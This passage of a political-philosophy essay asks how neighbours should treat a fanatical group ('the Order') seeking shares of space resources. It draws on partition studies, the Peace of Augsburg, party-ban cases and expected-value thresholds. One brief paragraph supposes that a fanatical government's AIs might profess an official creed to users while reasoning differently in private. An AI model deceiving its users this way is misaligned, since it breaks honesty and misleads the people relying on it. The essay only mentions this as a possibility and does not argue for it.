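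No group has ever had a galaxy to itself, so the evidence comes from smaller cases on Earth. These include radical parties that entered elections, fanatics who took over whole countries, and countries that split up after a war over religion or nationality.

### Radical parties in elections

Political scientists have tested an idea close to Rawls's prediction, the *inclusion-moderation hypothesis* that radical groups become more moderate when they take part in politics alongside their rivals. In *Can Islamists Become Moderates?*, Schwedler (2011) reviewed studies of Islamist parties and movements in the Middle East.

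The studies largely agree that groups change their behaviour when they benefit from it. A party that wants votes from outside its own group has to tone down its language. Once it has offices and known leaders, the police can also watch it more easily, so plotting a revolution becomes riskier. Güneş Murat Tezcür, who studied Turkey and Iran, points out that these incentives work even on people with no democratic convictions.

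Changes in belief are harder to show. Schwedler compared two parties that took part in elections in the 1990s, Jordan's Islamic Action Front and Yemen's Islah. Only the Jordanian party became more open to other views, and she thinks its internal debates were the reason. Its members debated at length whether Islam allowed them to take part in pluralist politics, voted, and accepted the result even when they lost. Islah was more divided and held no such debates. Janine Clark found that even in Jordan, many Islamists would not discuss with other parties anything they thought Islamic law had already settled.

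Carrie Wickham studied the founders of Egypt's Wasat Party, who left the Muslim Brotherhood in 1996. They had shunned leftists in the 1970s and 1980s but later worked with them for political reform. Wickham argues that positions they first took for tactical reasons gradually became matters of principle. But her strongest evidence concerns just two people, and the party still wanted a political system based on Islamic law. Schwedler adds that people can also learn to be radical, for example by dealing with a government that never intends to reform.

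Most of this research leaves out the groups that would most worry the Order's neighbours. Few of the parties studied had ever tried to overthrow a government by force, so the studies often show moderates becoming more moderate. Foreign researchers also tend to meet the parties' most liberal members. Omar Ashour did study armed groups. In Algeria in the 1990s, one group gave up violence, another tried to and failed, and a third became more extreme. He found that groups gave up violence when they faced repression, received inducements, had contact with outsiders, and had leaders their followers trusted.

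Schwedler finished her review as the Arab uprisings of 2011 were spreading, and Brookings' *Why we need to rethink political Islam* later concluded that dramatic events had challenged much of the conventional wisdom about Islamist movements. Turkey is a good reason to treat a party's good behaviour while others can restrain it as weak evidence of how it will behave when they can't. Berna Turam had described how Turkish Islamists and their secular opponents became more accepting of each other, in a country where the army had repeatedly removed governments it considered too religious. Althaus and colleagues now list Turkey among the democracies that are backsliding.

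### What a seal would take away

These pressures all come from other people, and sealing off a group's share would remove them. The research therefore gives little reason to expect a sealed share to have the effect elections sometimes have.

The Order could still become more tolerant from within. Asef Bayat argues that this happened in much of Iranian society after Islamists took over the state in 1979. The war with Iraq ended in 1988, and Ayatollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, died the next year. Students, women, religious intellectuals and even many state employees then began to call for democracy and individual rights, without giving up their faith. Many former revolutionaries warned that a religious state was bad for both religion and the state. They had reached this view after living under the doctrine, and no liberal party had to bargain with them first. But Iran was never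 sealed off from the outside world, and changing their beliefs did not give people control of the government.

Other believers keep their beliefs when a prediction fails. Katsafanas's *Fanaticism and Sacred Values* (2019) retells a case from an 1880 medical journal. Charles Freeman, a Massachusetts farmer, killed his daughter because he thought God required it, and convinced his fellow Adventists that she would rise on the third day. When she did not, he was untroubled, reasoning that a "day" in scripture might be any length of time.

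Katsafanas also argues that fanatics feel their sacred values are under threat when other people do not widely accept those values. If he is right, distance may not calm them. The Order's members would still know that 99% of humanity had rejected their faith, even if they never met an unbeliever. They might care less about unbelievers in another galaxy than about those next door, but nobody has tested this.

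### Mass killing since 1800

Fanatics who have controlled a country have a much worse record than radical parties. Althaus and colleagues counted 116 cases of intentional mass killing since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten deadliest caused 181 million of the 266 million deaths. They judged that fanaticism was a major cause of eight of those ten. Of the other two, they attribute the deaths in the Congo under King Leopold II mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers.

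They excluded epidemics and accidental famines because they wanted to know what people do on purpose. They argue that better technology should eventually prevent most accidental deaths, so people's aims will matter more in the far future. They also sorted deaths from mass violence by type of government. Totalitarian governments, which try to control almost all of private life, accounted for 60%, other authoritarian governments for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%. Fanatics, whether in any type of government or outside government, accounted for 69%.

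The researchers, who are not historians, acknowledge that many of these classifications are debatable. For example, they split the Second World War into three events but could have counted it as one. Because they start in 1800, they also exclude most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, each of which killed more than 15 million people.

One critic called the method circular, since it selects intentional killings and then finds that fanatics committed them. The researchers replied that people also kill intentionally for money or territory, as in the Congo. That is a fair answer, but they still judged each case knowing what they expected to find. They also doubted that including famines would change their findings much. The added famines would include Mao's Great Leap Forward, which they blame on ideology, and British colonial famines, where they think ideology probably contributed.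 The reader who blamed atrocities on imbalances of power compared ideology to a small rider on an elephant that would trample people anyway, and noted that the early Mongol Empire was religiously tolerant.

A larger problem is that the Order's neighbours can't use the list to work out what share of fanatics become killers, because it only shows how many of the worst killers were fanatics. The share they need must be far lower, since the study estimates that there are at least 500 million fanatics today, although most of them don't control a country. The study names Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as the three authoritarian states that fanatics clearly govern. All three treat many of their own people brutally, but none has killed on the scale of the ten worst cases.

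The history of Hitler and Lenin counts against the idea that fanatics become milder once they have a country to run. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* almost a decade before he took power, and Lenin was calling for a "war of extermination" in 1906. Governing gave them the means to act on views they already held. However, both examples come from the worst atrocities, and a list of those would leave out any leader who became milder after gaining power.

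Korea may be the closest real example of a sealed share. Althaus and colleagues treat its division in the mid-twentieth century as almost a natural experiment, because one people came to live under two very different governments. South Koreans are now more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans, nearly half of whom are malnourished. The North Korean government runs political prison camps and does not let people leave. The division has kept a tense peace, with no full-scale war since 1953, but it has left 26 million people in the North living under these conditions.

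### How the worst governments ended

Peaceful protest has brought down many governments, as a large study by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan shows. But Althaus and colleagues, who cite that study, observe that protesters have never overthrown the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and the governments of North Korea and Iran, founded in 1948 and 1979, were still in power when Althaus and colleagues published their own study in 2026. Foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, but strong defences could make such intervention impossible in space.

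The death of a leader has changed such groups more reliably. The Soviet Union released many political prisoners after Stalin died in 1953. After Mao's death in 1976, the Chinese Communist Party gave up his most destructive policies and became, in the words of Althaus and colleagues, a "pragmatic technocracy". It remains authoritarian but is no longer fanatical in their sense. The shift that Bayat describes in Iran also followed the death of the revolution's leader. Successors had their own interests, had seen what the old policies did, and could change course without admitting that they themselves had been wrong.

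### Rulers who never die

Future rulers may not have successors. In an essay for Forethought on lasting influence, MacAskill calls death a natural limit on any set of values and describes several ways technology could remove that limit. The result would be *lock-in*, in which a society's values or rulers become fixed and later change is very unlikely.

A ruler might live indefinitely through medicine or as a digital copy. MacAskill imagines Stalin making enough copies of himself to fill the Politburo, the police and the army. Rulers who were willing to die could still choose their successors' values in detail, because most new minds would probably be AIs that someone had designed. A government could also design citizens who sincerely supported it, so it would not need to spy on them. Believers might edit their own minds so that no evidence could change their beliefs.

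Rulers could also leave the enforcement of their laws to an AI. They would train it to uphold a written constitution, put it in charge of the police and the army, and keep copies in many places so that nobody could destroy them all. Occasionally they would run an original copy to check that later versions had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means. The plan would work only if people could give an AI a goal and be sure it would keep that goal, which nobody can reliably do yet.

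Lock-in would be terrible for dissenters, but it could make the neighbours either safer or less safe. If the Order's permanent constitution banned attacks on other shares, an AI that enforced it would be more dependable than any promise from a human ruler. If the constitution commanded conquest, waiting for the Order to soften would be pointless. The neighbours therefore have a strong reason to inspect such a constitution before it takes effect. MacAskill thinks two powers could also use this kind of AI to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it.

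Some gentle societies could also lock in their values and lose the chance to correct their mistakes. A rule against permanent constitutions would therefore make sense for every share, with an exception for promises not to attack anyone.

### Whether closed societies fall behind

On the hopeful view, fanatics will be too backward to endanger anyone. Althaus and colleagues think open societies have advantages that grow over time. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the Nazis dismissed relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics", and many of the scientists they drove out went on to help defeat them. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to one of the deadliest famines in history. Fanatics are also bad at making allies, since they tend to regard one another as enemies.

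But fanatical governments can think clearly about weapons. The Nazis built the V-2 rocket, and the Soviet Union built nuclear bombs, partly by stealing foreign secrets. Katsafanas finds a similar pattern in individuals such as Freeman, who was calm and rational about almost everything and irrational on only one point. Althaus and colleagues suggest that a fanatical government's AIs might similarly profess the official creed to their users while reasoning accurately in private.

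If its share were sealed, the Order couldn't steal its neighbours' inventions, but its scientists couldn't emigrate either. Its backwardness would also matter less over time if technology has a limit. Once its neighbours reached that limit, the Order could catch up however slowly it worked, and its strength would then depend mainly on its resources.

Poverty alone does not bring a government down. North Korea probably spends about a quarter of its national income on its armed forces and nuclear weapons while many of its people go hungry. So the backwardness of closed societies might protect the Order's neighbours for a while, but it is unlikely to help the Order's own members.

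### The Peace of Augsburg

Whether a division keeps the peace between territories is a separate question from what happens inside them. The best-known attempt to divide land by creed began in 1555 in the Holy Roman Empire, then a loose union of several hundred territories in central Europe. After Emperor Charles V failed to force its Lutheran princes back into the Catholic Church, his brother Ferdinand negotiated a settlement with the princes at Augsburg.

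The Peace of Augsburg (1555) let each prince choose Catholicism or Lutheranism for his whole territory and forbade the others to attack him for it. Lawyers later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio*, "whose realm, his religion". Subjects who refused to conform could sell their property and leave. Self-governing cities that already had both Catholic and Lutheran churches had to keep both.

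Nearly everyone who agreed to the Peace of Augsburg in 1555 held an intolerant doctrine by the definition used here. The princes did not believe that their subjects had a right to choose a religion, and many thought their neighbours were leading souls to hell. Even so, the Empire avoided a general religious war for 63 years. France did not divide its territory by religion, and Catholics and Protestants fought eight civil wars there between 1562 and 1598. Intolerant people can evidently keep to a partition for a long time when they think war would be worse.

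The settlement also had gaps that grew more dangerous. It protected only Catholics and those who accepted the main Lutheran statement of faith. In the early 1560s the ruler of the Palatinate, one of the most important princes, adopted Calvinism, a newer form of Protestantism, and other princes followed. These Calvinist princes had to pretend that their beliefs fitted the Lutheran statement, and their enemies could always say that the treaty did not cover them.

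The status of church lands caused even more trouble. Many bishops governed territories as princes. Ferdinand added a clause requiring any bishop who became Protestant to give up his office and lands, but the Lutherans never accepted it. In 1582 the Archbishop of Cologne converted. He soon married and tried to keep his territory. He was one of the seven men who elected the emperor, and three of the others were already Protestant, so his vote would have given the Protestants a majority. Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out in a war that lasted until 1588.

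Smaller quarrels then destroyed what trust remained. In 1606 Protestants in the mixed city of Donauwörth attacked a Catholic procession. The emperor outlawed the city, and the Duke of Bavaria occupied it and made it Catholic. Protestant princes formed a military alliance in 1608, and Catholic princes formed their own a year later.

The Thirty Years' War, which killed several million people, began in Bohemia, where an agreement let Protestants build churches on royal land. Protestants claimed that this included land belonging to the Catholic Church. The authorities closed one of the disputed churches and tore down another. In May 1618, Protestant nobles responded by throwing two of the king's governors out of a window in Prague Castle, and their revolt grew into the wider war. Religion was not the only motive, since Catholic France eventually fought alongside Protestant Sweden.

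### What Westphalia changed

The Peace of Westphalia, the set of treaties that ended the war in 1648, filled several of these gaps. They gave Calvinists the same legal protection as Lutherans. The negotiators used the start of 1624 as the reference date for settling who owned which church. In most places, whichever group had held a church or worshipped in public that year could continue to do so.

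This took away much of the power that Augsburg had given princes. A prince who changed his religion could no longer make his subjects change theirs. When the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic in 1697 to become king of Poland, Saxony stayed Lutheran. Many people whose faith had no public churches in 1624 gained the right to worship at home. In the Empire's assembly, Catholics and Protestants discussed religious disputes separately and then had to agree, so neither side could outvote the other.

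The protection had limits. The Habsburg emperors exempted most of their own lands from it, and in 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg ordered about 20,000 Protestants to leave, giving those without property only eight days. But the Empire never had another religious war on the scale of the Thirty Years' War. Exhaustion and the changing interests of the great powers probably contributed to this, along with the treaties.

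The negotiators at Westphalia made peace between rulers partly by limiting what each could do to his own subjects. A sealed share would return to the older Augsburg system and be worse in one way, because Augsburg let dissenters leave.

Dividing space by headcount would avoid the Calvinists' problem, since it requires no list of approved doctrines, but the problem of Cologne would remain. Suppose the leader of a neighbouring share converted to the Order's faith and tried to bring the whole territory with him. The Order would call this a free choice, while the leader's subjects and the other groups might call it a conquest. Owners would need to agree in advance that a leader's conversion transfers only the leader's personal property.

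### Partition after civil war

In the 1990s the political scientist Chaim Kaufmann argued that after a bloody ethnic civil war, the groups often have to live apart, because the war has hardened their identities and each can easily recognise members of the other. People in mixed areas also face a *security dilemma*, in which anything one group does to protect itself looks to the other like preparation for an attack, so each has a reason to strike first. Kaufmann thought that moving the groups into separate, defensible territories would remove this reason.

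Sambanis (2000), in *Partition as a Solution to Ethnic War*, studied 125 civil wars since 1944, 21 of which had led to partition, and found that partition did not help prevent another war. A simple count from his list of cases is consistent with this.

| Wars in Sambanis's list | Number | At least two years without war | At least two years without lesser violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| With partition | 21 | 16 (76%) | 11 (52%) |
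| Without partition | 104 | 77 (74%) | 48 (46%) |
| Without partition, leaving out eight unfinished wars | 96 | 77 (80%) | 48 (50%) |

Such a count can't show whether partition helps, because people may choose it after the wars that are hardest to end. Sambanis allowed for differences in the wars and countries and still found no benefit.

Chapman and Roeder (2007), in *Partition as a Solution to Wars of Nationalism*, reached the opposite conclusion. They reanalysed 72 of the wars and counted a partition only if it had created a new sovereign state. They found that partition was more likely to preserve peace than a single government, regional self-rule or an unofficial separation. They argued that two governments have fewer decisions to make together, and that anyone who wants to restart the fighting has to cross an international border. But only seven of the wars had ended in this kind of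 partition, and peace had lasted at least two years in six of them.

With so few cases, the way researchers classify one of them can change the result. Croatia broke away from Yugoslavia in 1991 and was soon fighting Serbs who wanted to break away from Croatia. Chapman and Roeder dated the partition to the end of that war, in 1995, and so counted it as a success. In *What's in a Line?* (2009), Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl dated it to 1991, which makes it a failure. Changing the date reduced the estimated benefit of partition by 44%. They also found that the benefit was no longer statistically significant when they counted only a return to full-scale war.

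They then built a new list of 145 civil wars between 1945 and 1999, with either 12 or 22 partitions depending on how strictly they defined the term. They found no significant effect of partition on whether war returned under either definition. Higher incomes and faster economic growth after the war were better predictors of peace. Some of their tests suggested that partition reduced violence short of war, but that result was unstable. They describe their evidence as suggestive and do not claim to have proved that partition never works.

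Supporters of partition reply that most partitions leave minorities on the wrong side of the border. In *Partitioning to Peace*, Johnson (2008) measured how completely each partition had separated the groups. Where the separation was complete, neither war nor lesser violence returned for at least five years. Cyprus seems to support him, since a partial separation in 1964 was followed by war in 1974, and a nearly complete one was followed by a long peace. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl read the case differently. Greek and Turkish Cypriots had mostly stopped fighting each other by 1968, and the 1974 war began when officers from Greece staged a coup and Turkey invaded. Turkey's much larger army has helped prevent another war.

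### Shares with no common border

Distant shares would come closer to complete separation than any partition on Earth. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which separated in 1971, may be the best comparison. They have not fought each other since, and Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl point out that India lies between them and would be hard for an army to cross. Ethiopia and Eritrea share a border, and they fought a war over territory five years after they separated. Two pairs of countries prove very little, but it makes sense that countries fight less when they don't share a border. The comparison is weaker for shares inside one galaxy, whose owners could still quarrel over the star systems between them.

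Even if the shares were far apart, some of the Order's children would lose their faith, and some people in other shares would adopt it. In a security dilemma, a powerful state nearby can protect members of its own group across the border, but it can also use their safety as a reason to invade. The Order might invade a neighbour and claim to be protecting believers there, or a neighbour might invade the Order to rescue its dissenters. Letting those believers and dissenters move would remove much of the excuse for either invasion.

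Partition can also split the group that gains territory. Irish nationalists fought a civil war in 1922 and 1923 over the treaty that gave them self-government. The Order's members might likewise turn on one another once they had no unbelievers to oppose, and the winners might be more aggressive than the leaders who agreed to the division.

How a group obtains its territory may also matter. Fearon (2004) argues in *Separatist Wars, Partition, and World Order* that if great powers reward violent movements with states, they encourage other movements to become violent. An equal division among persons would avoid this, because the Order would receive its ten shares without threatening anyone.

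All these studies are a poor guide to the Order because they cover only groups that had already fought a civil war, and they usually check whether peace lasted for two to five years. Sambanis and Schulhofer-Wohl left out peaceful separations, such as the split of Czechoslovakia in 1993, because those did not carry the same risks. The Order has attacked nobody, so its separation would be more like Czechoslovakia's than Croatia's. Czechs and Slovaks have stayed at peace, but neither wanted to rule the other, whereas the Order wants to rule its neighbours.

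## What proof of danger is enough

The Order's neighbours would have to judge it before it had attacked anyone, knowing little except that it wants everyone to live under its rule. Judges facing similar decisions about agitators and extremist parties have asked what the person or group aims to do, whether they could succeed, and how soon the harm would come. Judges disagree about how much proof of each to require, partly because imprisoning someone for a speech, dissolving a party and cutting off its public money don't all call for the same evidence.

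### Two American rules about speech

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the US Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government. It adopted Judge Learned Hand's rule that courts should weigh the gravity of an evil, "discounted by its improbability", against the loss of free speech. Under this rule, a revolution is so grave that even a small chance of one many years away might be enough to justify restricting speech.

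The Court required much stronger proof of danger in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), when it overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked of taking revenge on the government. Since then, a state may punish people for advocating force only if they mean to produce "imminent lawless action" and are likely to succeed, so it can't prosecute someone for calling for a revolution in ten years' time.

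Under Hand's rule, the chance of harm needed to justify action shrinks towards zero as the possible harm grows, and arguments about galaxies always involve enormous harms. *Brandenburg* avoids this problem and would protect the Order's sermons. But it covers only speech, so American police may still arrest people building bombs for an attack next year. The Order's neighbours could apply *Brandenburg* to its preaching, but they would still need a different test for its shipyards.

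### Waiting for a constitutional crisis

In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* (1981), Rawls complained that Hand's rule had become "a maxim of decision theory", suited to people who justify everything by its net benefit to society. He thought Justice Louis Brandeis came closer to the truth in 1927 by arguing that people should answer a dangerous doctrine if they have time, and that only an emergency can justify silencing anyone. On this view, imminence matters because free discussion is a democracy's normal defence, and discussion takes time.

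Rawls set a higher bar than Brandeis for restricting political speech. He thought even a war that threatened to destroy the state was not reason enough. In his view, a government may restrict such speech only in a "constitutional crisis", when free institutions can no longer work effectively or take the steps they need to preserve themselves. Rawls concluded that the United States had never had such a crisis, since it held free elections even during its civil war. He also rejected the Supreme Court's fear, in a 1925 case, that one revolutionary spark might smoulder and then burst into a great fire. He argued that where people can speak freely, others hear their grievances before they become dangerous.

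The political theorist Vicente Medina, in *Militant Intolerant People*, objects that under this standard a state would act too late. Extremists of the left and right used their legal freedoms to help bring down the Weimar Republic and the Second Spanish Republic, and Medina thinks it could be suicidal for a state to wait until such groups create a crisis before acting against them. Institutions that can no longer protect themselves may also be too weak to enforce a restriction. Medina adds that the idea of a constitutional crisis is vague and hard to reconcile with Rawls's approval of *Brandenburg*, which lets a state act sooner.

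The historical cases are less clear than Medina suggests. Rawls blamed Weimar's fall on traditional elites who would not support the republic. If he was right, silencing the extremists might not have saved it. Medina also concedes that officials often exaggerate emergencies to silence critics.

Rawls allowed one exception that matters a great deal for separate shares. He thought a country with a strong democratic tradition might never face a constitutional crisis unless it was "simply overwhelmed from the outside". Any attack by the Order would come from outside. Its neighbours could have excellent institutions until its projectiles arrived, so they can't rely on institutional failure to warn them. Rawls's strict rule is a good guide to what they should let the Order say to their citizens, but his security condition is a better guide to what they should let it build, because it requires only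 a sincere and reasonable belief that they are in danger.

### *Refah Partisi v. Turkey*

The European Court of Human Rights took a middle course in *Refah Partisi v. Turkey* (2003). Refah, an Islamist party, led Turkey's coalition government from 1996 to 1997, and Turkey's Constitutional Court dissolved it in 1998. The European judges unanimously accepted the ban after asking whether the risk to democracy was sufficiently imminent, whether the leaders' words and acts represented the party, and whether these together amounted to a plan for an undemocratic society. Refah's leaders had supported Islamic law and separate legal systems for different religions, and some had spoken ambiguously about using force.

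The judges also considered whether Refah could carry out its plan. It had won about 22% of the vote in 1995, and a poll in early 1997 put it at 38%, so it might soon have governed without partners. They held that a state need not wait until a party has taken power and begun to act on its plan. Their standard for "imminent" danger was therefore much looser than the one in *Brandenburg*, since Refah might have needed several years to carry out its plan.

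The ban did not end the movement. Former members of Refah, including Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, founded a new party that presented itself as conservative and democratic. It won the general election of November 2002, three months before the European judgment. The ban may have made these politicians more moderate, or only more careful about what they said.

### Why Germany did not ban the NPD

The fullest modern test comes from Germany, where the constitution lets judges ban parties that seek to undermine or abolish the free democratic order. In January 2017, the Federal Constitutional Court unanimously refused to ban the National Democratic Party (NPD), which wanted an authoritarian state for an ethnically defined "people's community". The court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 17 January 2017* (2017) call a party ban the sharpest weapon, "albeit a double-edged one", that a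 democracy has against an organised enemy.

The judges first looked for the NPD's real aims, which could differ from its published programme. Speeches, training materials and party newspapers count as evidence of such aims. The judges had no doubt that the NPD's aims were unconstitutional.

Judges can ban a party only if it works systematically towards its aims as well as holding them, because the constitution allows bans on organisations but not on opinions. The party's work must amount to "qualified preparation" for abolishing the democratic order, but it need not break any law. The NPD met this condition too.

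Germany's National Democratic Party (NPD) failed the last part of the Federal Constitutional Court's test for banning a party, which the court calls *potentiality*. Judges need specific and weighty indications that the party could succeed. They consider its membership, money, organisation, election results, allies and methods. According to the court's summary, *No prohibition of the National Democratic Party of Germany* (2017), the NPD had fewer than 6,000 members and one seat in the European Parliament, and the other parties in the federal and state parliaments refused to form coalitions with it. It had won 1.3% of the vote in the 2013 federal election. The judges thought it entirely impossible that the NPD would achieve its aims by democratic means.

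When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court banned the Communist Party in 1956, it held that a party could be unconstitutional even if it had no prospect of success in the foreseeable future. In 2017 the court abandoned that view, seeing no need for a preventive ban on a party that could not succeed.

The judges did not require an immediate danger, since a ban is meant to stop one from arising. They said that a party's use of force would usually meet the test, because it is evidence of both the party's aims and its chances of achieving them. An "atmosphere of fear" could count in the same way, even if it was limited to one region. The NPD had intimidated some people, but the judges left this to the police and the criminal courts.

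The court also will not ban a party if the case rests essentially on material that the state's informants helped to write, and the state may not keep informants among the party's leaders during the proceedings. The Order's neighbours would need a similar rule. If their agents had helped to run the Order's shipyards, invasion plans found there would prove little about the Order.

With 1% of humanity, the Order would have about the same share of support as the NPD had in 2013. But the NPD needed to win over millions of voters, whereas the Order would only need working weapons. Its neighbours should therefore judge its potential by what it can build rather than by its number of members.

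### Taking away the party's money

Germany's parliament responded by amending the constitution to let the court cut off public funding to parties like the NPD. The court first used this power in January 2024, according to Landtag Rheinland-Pfalz's *Ausschluss der Partei Die Heimat (vormals NPD) von der Parteienfinanzierung* (2024). The NPD, by then called Die Heimat ("The Homeland"), lost its right to state funding for six years.

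The party had become even weaker since 2017. It won 0.1% of the vote in the 2021 federal election and was already ineligible for subsidies. DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* (2024) called the case partly symbolic, though the ruling also ended the party's tax relief.

The court's account, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), explains why a party with no real chance of success could lose its state funding but not be banned. To cut funding, judges need proof that a party is taking significant, planned action to undermine or abolish the democratic order, but its chances of success are irrelevant. The court reasoned that parties have a claim to equal opportunities only if they respect basic democratic principles. Citizens also keep their right to democratic self-determination when the state stops funding a party they support.

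People who want to refuse the Order a share could cite this judgment. They would be withholding resources without suppressing anyone, so they might say they need no evidence that the Order could win a war.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because refusing the Order a share could leave its members with no galaxies forever. Die Heimat lost a subsidy for six years and kept its members, donations and right to stand for election. Public money for parties is also meant to support democratic competition, which Die Heimat wants to end, but an equal share rests on people's equal claims to unowned resources, which the Order could accept.

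The funding test also ignores whether the party could do any harm, so it is less a test of danger than a way of deciding whom the public should support. It would suit benefits beyond the basic share, such as help with building ships or permission to buy more galaxies, especially if the group could apply again after some years. Permanently refusing people their basic share is closer to a ban, so it should require evidence that the group could succeed.

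### The dispute over the AfD

Germans are now arguing about a far stronger party. Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8% of the vote in the state of Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026. On 8 December the state parliament elected the AfD's candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, as premier, with 44 of the 83 votes. He is the first far-right politician to lead a German state since the Second World War, according to Xinhua's *AfD wins first German state premiership in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026). The AfD holds only 39 seats, so it will need other parties' votes to pass laws. The state's domestic intelligence agency classifies the party's local branch as right-wing extremist. The AfD leads national polls, according to Chronicle.lu's *Germany's AfD in push to appoint 1st-ever state premier in Saxony-Anhalt* (2026).

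Only Germany's federal government or one of the two houses of parliament can ask the Constitutional Court to ban a party, and the court has banned only two in 75 years, according to Tageblatt's *Debatte über AfD-Verbot* (2026). In late November the AfD's leader, Alice Weidel, said she expected an application in 2027, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Sie werden es probieren* (2026). Seven state premiers would support a joint review of whether the party is constitutional, according to *AfD-Verbot* by Campact, a group that campaigns for a ban.

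Supporters of a ban on the AfD worry about delay, much as Loewenstein did in the 1930s. In August more than a thousand lawyers signed an open letter calling for immediate proceedings. n-tv's *Über 1000 Juristen fordern Verbotsverfahren gegen die AfD* (2026) reported the letter under the words "act before it is too late". The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, and the premier of Baden-Württemberg, Cem Özdemir, want a court to decide but expect a result narrower than a ban on the whole party, according to n-tv's *Pistorius und Özdemir werben für AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). Correctiv's *Debatte um AfD-Verbot* cites a May poll in which 47% opposed a ban and 38% supported one.

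The AfD clearly has a chance of success, so the legal argument would mainly concern its aims and whether its most extreme members speak for the whole party. But its popularity also makes a ban more difficult. In Saxony-Anhalt, judges would be dissolving a party that more than four in ten voters had chosen.

A test that includes ability can therefore leave only a short time to act. Before then a party is too weak to justify a ban, and afterwards it may be too popular for the state to enforce one. The Order's neighbours could have the same trouble, because an Order strong enough to win a war might also be too strong to disarm.

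| Test | What it permits | Aim | Ability | Nearness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dennis* (1951) | Punishing advocacy | Overthrowing the government | A small chance may do if the harm is grave | Not required |
| *Brandenburg* (1969) | Punishing advocacy | Inciting lawless action | Likely to succeed | Imminent |
| Rawls's constitutional crisis | Restricting political speech | No separate test | Free institutions can't protect themselves | Already happening |
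| *Refah* (2003) | Dissolving a party | An undemocratic society | A real chance of power | Fairly near, but possibly years away |
| German ban (2017) | Dissolving a party | Abolishing or undermining democracy, with systematic action | Success is at least possible | Not required |
| German funding cut (2024) | Withholding public money for six years | The same, with planned action | Not required | Not required |

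### The Order in numbers

Hand's rule can require little evidence of danger, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the Order's ten shares are 1% of the total, and refusing them would lose only 0.5% of all the value the future could contain, because other groups would put the shares to some use. Suppose also that an attack by the Order would destroy 40% of all value. If the Order has a chance *p* of attacking, the expected loss from giving it the shares is 40% × *p*. Refusal is then worthwhile when *p* is above 0.5 / 40, or 1.25%.

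This assumes that nobody could do anything later. If a later response would stop four attacks in five, at negligible cost, giving the Order its shares would cost only 8% × *p* on average. The threshold rises to 0.5 / 8, or 6.25%. In general, it is

*p*\* = *c* / (*L*(1 − *s*))

where *c* is the cost of refusal, *L* is the loss from a successful attack, and *s* is the fraction of attacks that a later response would stop.

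The formula gives some support to Brandeis's view, even for people who care only about harms and benefits. Waiting does little harm as long as a later response would work. The time to act is when the last good chance to respond is about to pass, which may be long before the attack. People who apply Hand's rule will act too early if they forget to count what they could still do later.

Even so, both thresholds are far below anything a court would accept as proof. If people refused shares to every group with exactly a 6.25% chance of attacking, 15 out of 16 of those groups would never have attacked anyone. At 1.25%, it would be 79 out of 80. Members of these harmless groups would bear most of the loss, while everyone else became safer. Rawls would reject this trade because he does not let a majority restrict a minority for a greater total benefit.

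Ignoring small risks would not be safe either. If a hundred groups each had an independent 1.25% chance of attacking, there would be about a 72% chance of at least one attack. This is a good reason to apply precautions such as inspection to every owner.

### When the choice is hard to reverse

If nobody could defend against the Order or dislodge it once it had settled its galaxies, *s* would be zero and the threshold would fall back to 1.25%. Irreversibility seems at first to favour refusal.

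But refusing a share can be just as final if someone else settles the galaxies. Holding them in trust for a while is less drastic. Suppose a delay would cost 0.05% of all value, a tenth as much as permanent refusal, and would expose half of all would-be attackers before they received anything. If a later response would still stop four in five of the rest, the best choice depends on the chance of attack:

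- below 1.25%, give the Order its shares at once;
- between 1.25% and 11.25%, delay;
- above 11.25%, refuse.

These figures don't include the small extra loss from refusing shares to the attackers whom the delay exposes. Delay may be the best choice over a wider range still, since even a million years of waiting would put very few galaxies out of reach. However, a delay is worthwhile only if people would learn something from it, and they would learn nothing from watching a group that could easily behave well throughout.

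### When warnings come slowly

A later response can work only if the neighbours notice the danger in time. The next table assumes they stop four in five of the attacks they notice and none of the others.

| Chance of noticing in time | Attacks stopped | Chance of attack above which refusal pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 40% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.25% |

Great distances make news old, but they also give defenders more warning of a fleet. Light from the launch always arrives before the ships. If a fleet starts *D* light years away and travels at a fraction *v* of the speed of light, anyone who can see the launch has a warning of

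*D*(1/*v* − 1) years.

A fleet from Andromeda travelling at 99% of the speed of light would give the Milky Way about 25,000 years to prepare. At 99.9% it would give 2,500 years. A fleet from a star 100 light years away at 99% would give only one year, and a laser would give no warning from any distance.

Distant owners can therefore often wait until they see ships coming. Close neighbours and anyone who could not survive a laser attack need to see the preparations. Inspection could reasonably be much stricter inside a galaxy than between galaxies.

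### When somebody is lying

Evidence of danger is useful only if it is more common among attackers than among peaceful groups. Suppose the neighbours start by giving the Order a 2% chance of attacking, then learn that its creed calls for universal rule. If 90% of attackers and 30% of peaceful groups have such a creed, the chance rises to only 5.8%, which is still below the 6.25% threshold.

A secret shipyard would be much stronger evidence. If inspectors would find one in 60% of attackers' shares and 3% of peaceful ones, finding one would raise the chance that a share's holder is an attacker from 2% to 29%, while finding none would lower it to 0.8%.

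Suppose attackers become so good at hiding their shipyards that inspectors find them in only 6% of attackers' shares. Inspectors still find shipyards in 3% of peaceful shares, whose owners hide their defences out of fear. A discovery now raises the chance that a share belongs to an attacker to only 3.9%, and a clean inspection lowers it to only 1.9%, so inspectors learn little from either result.

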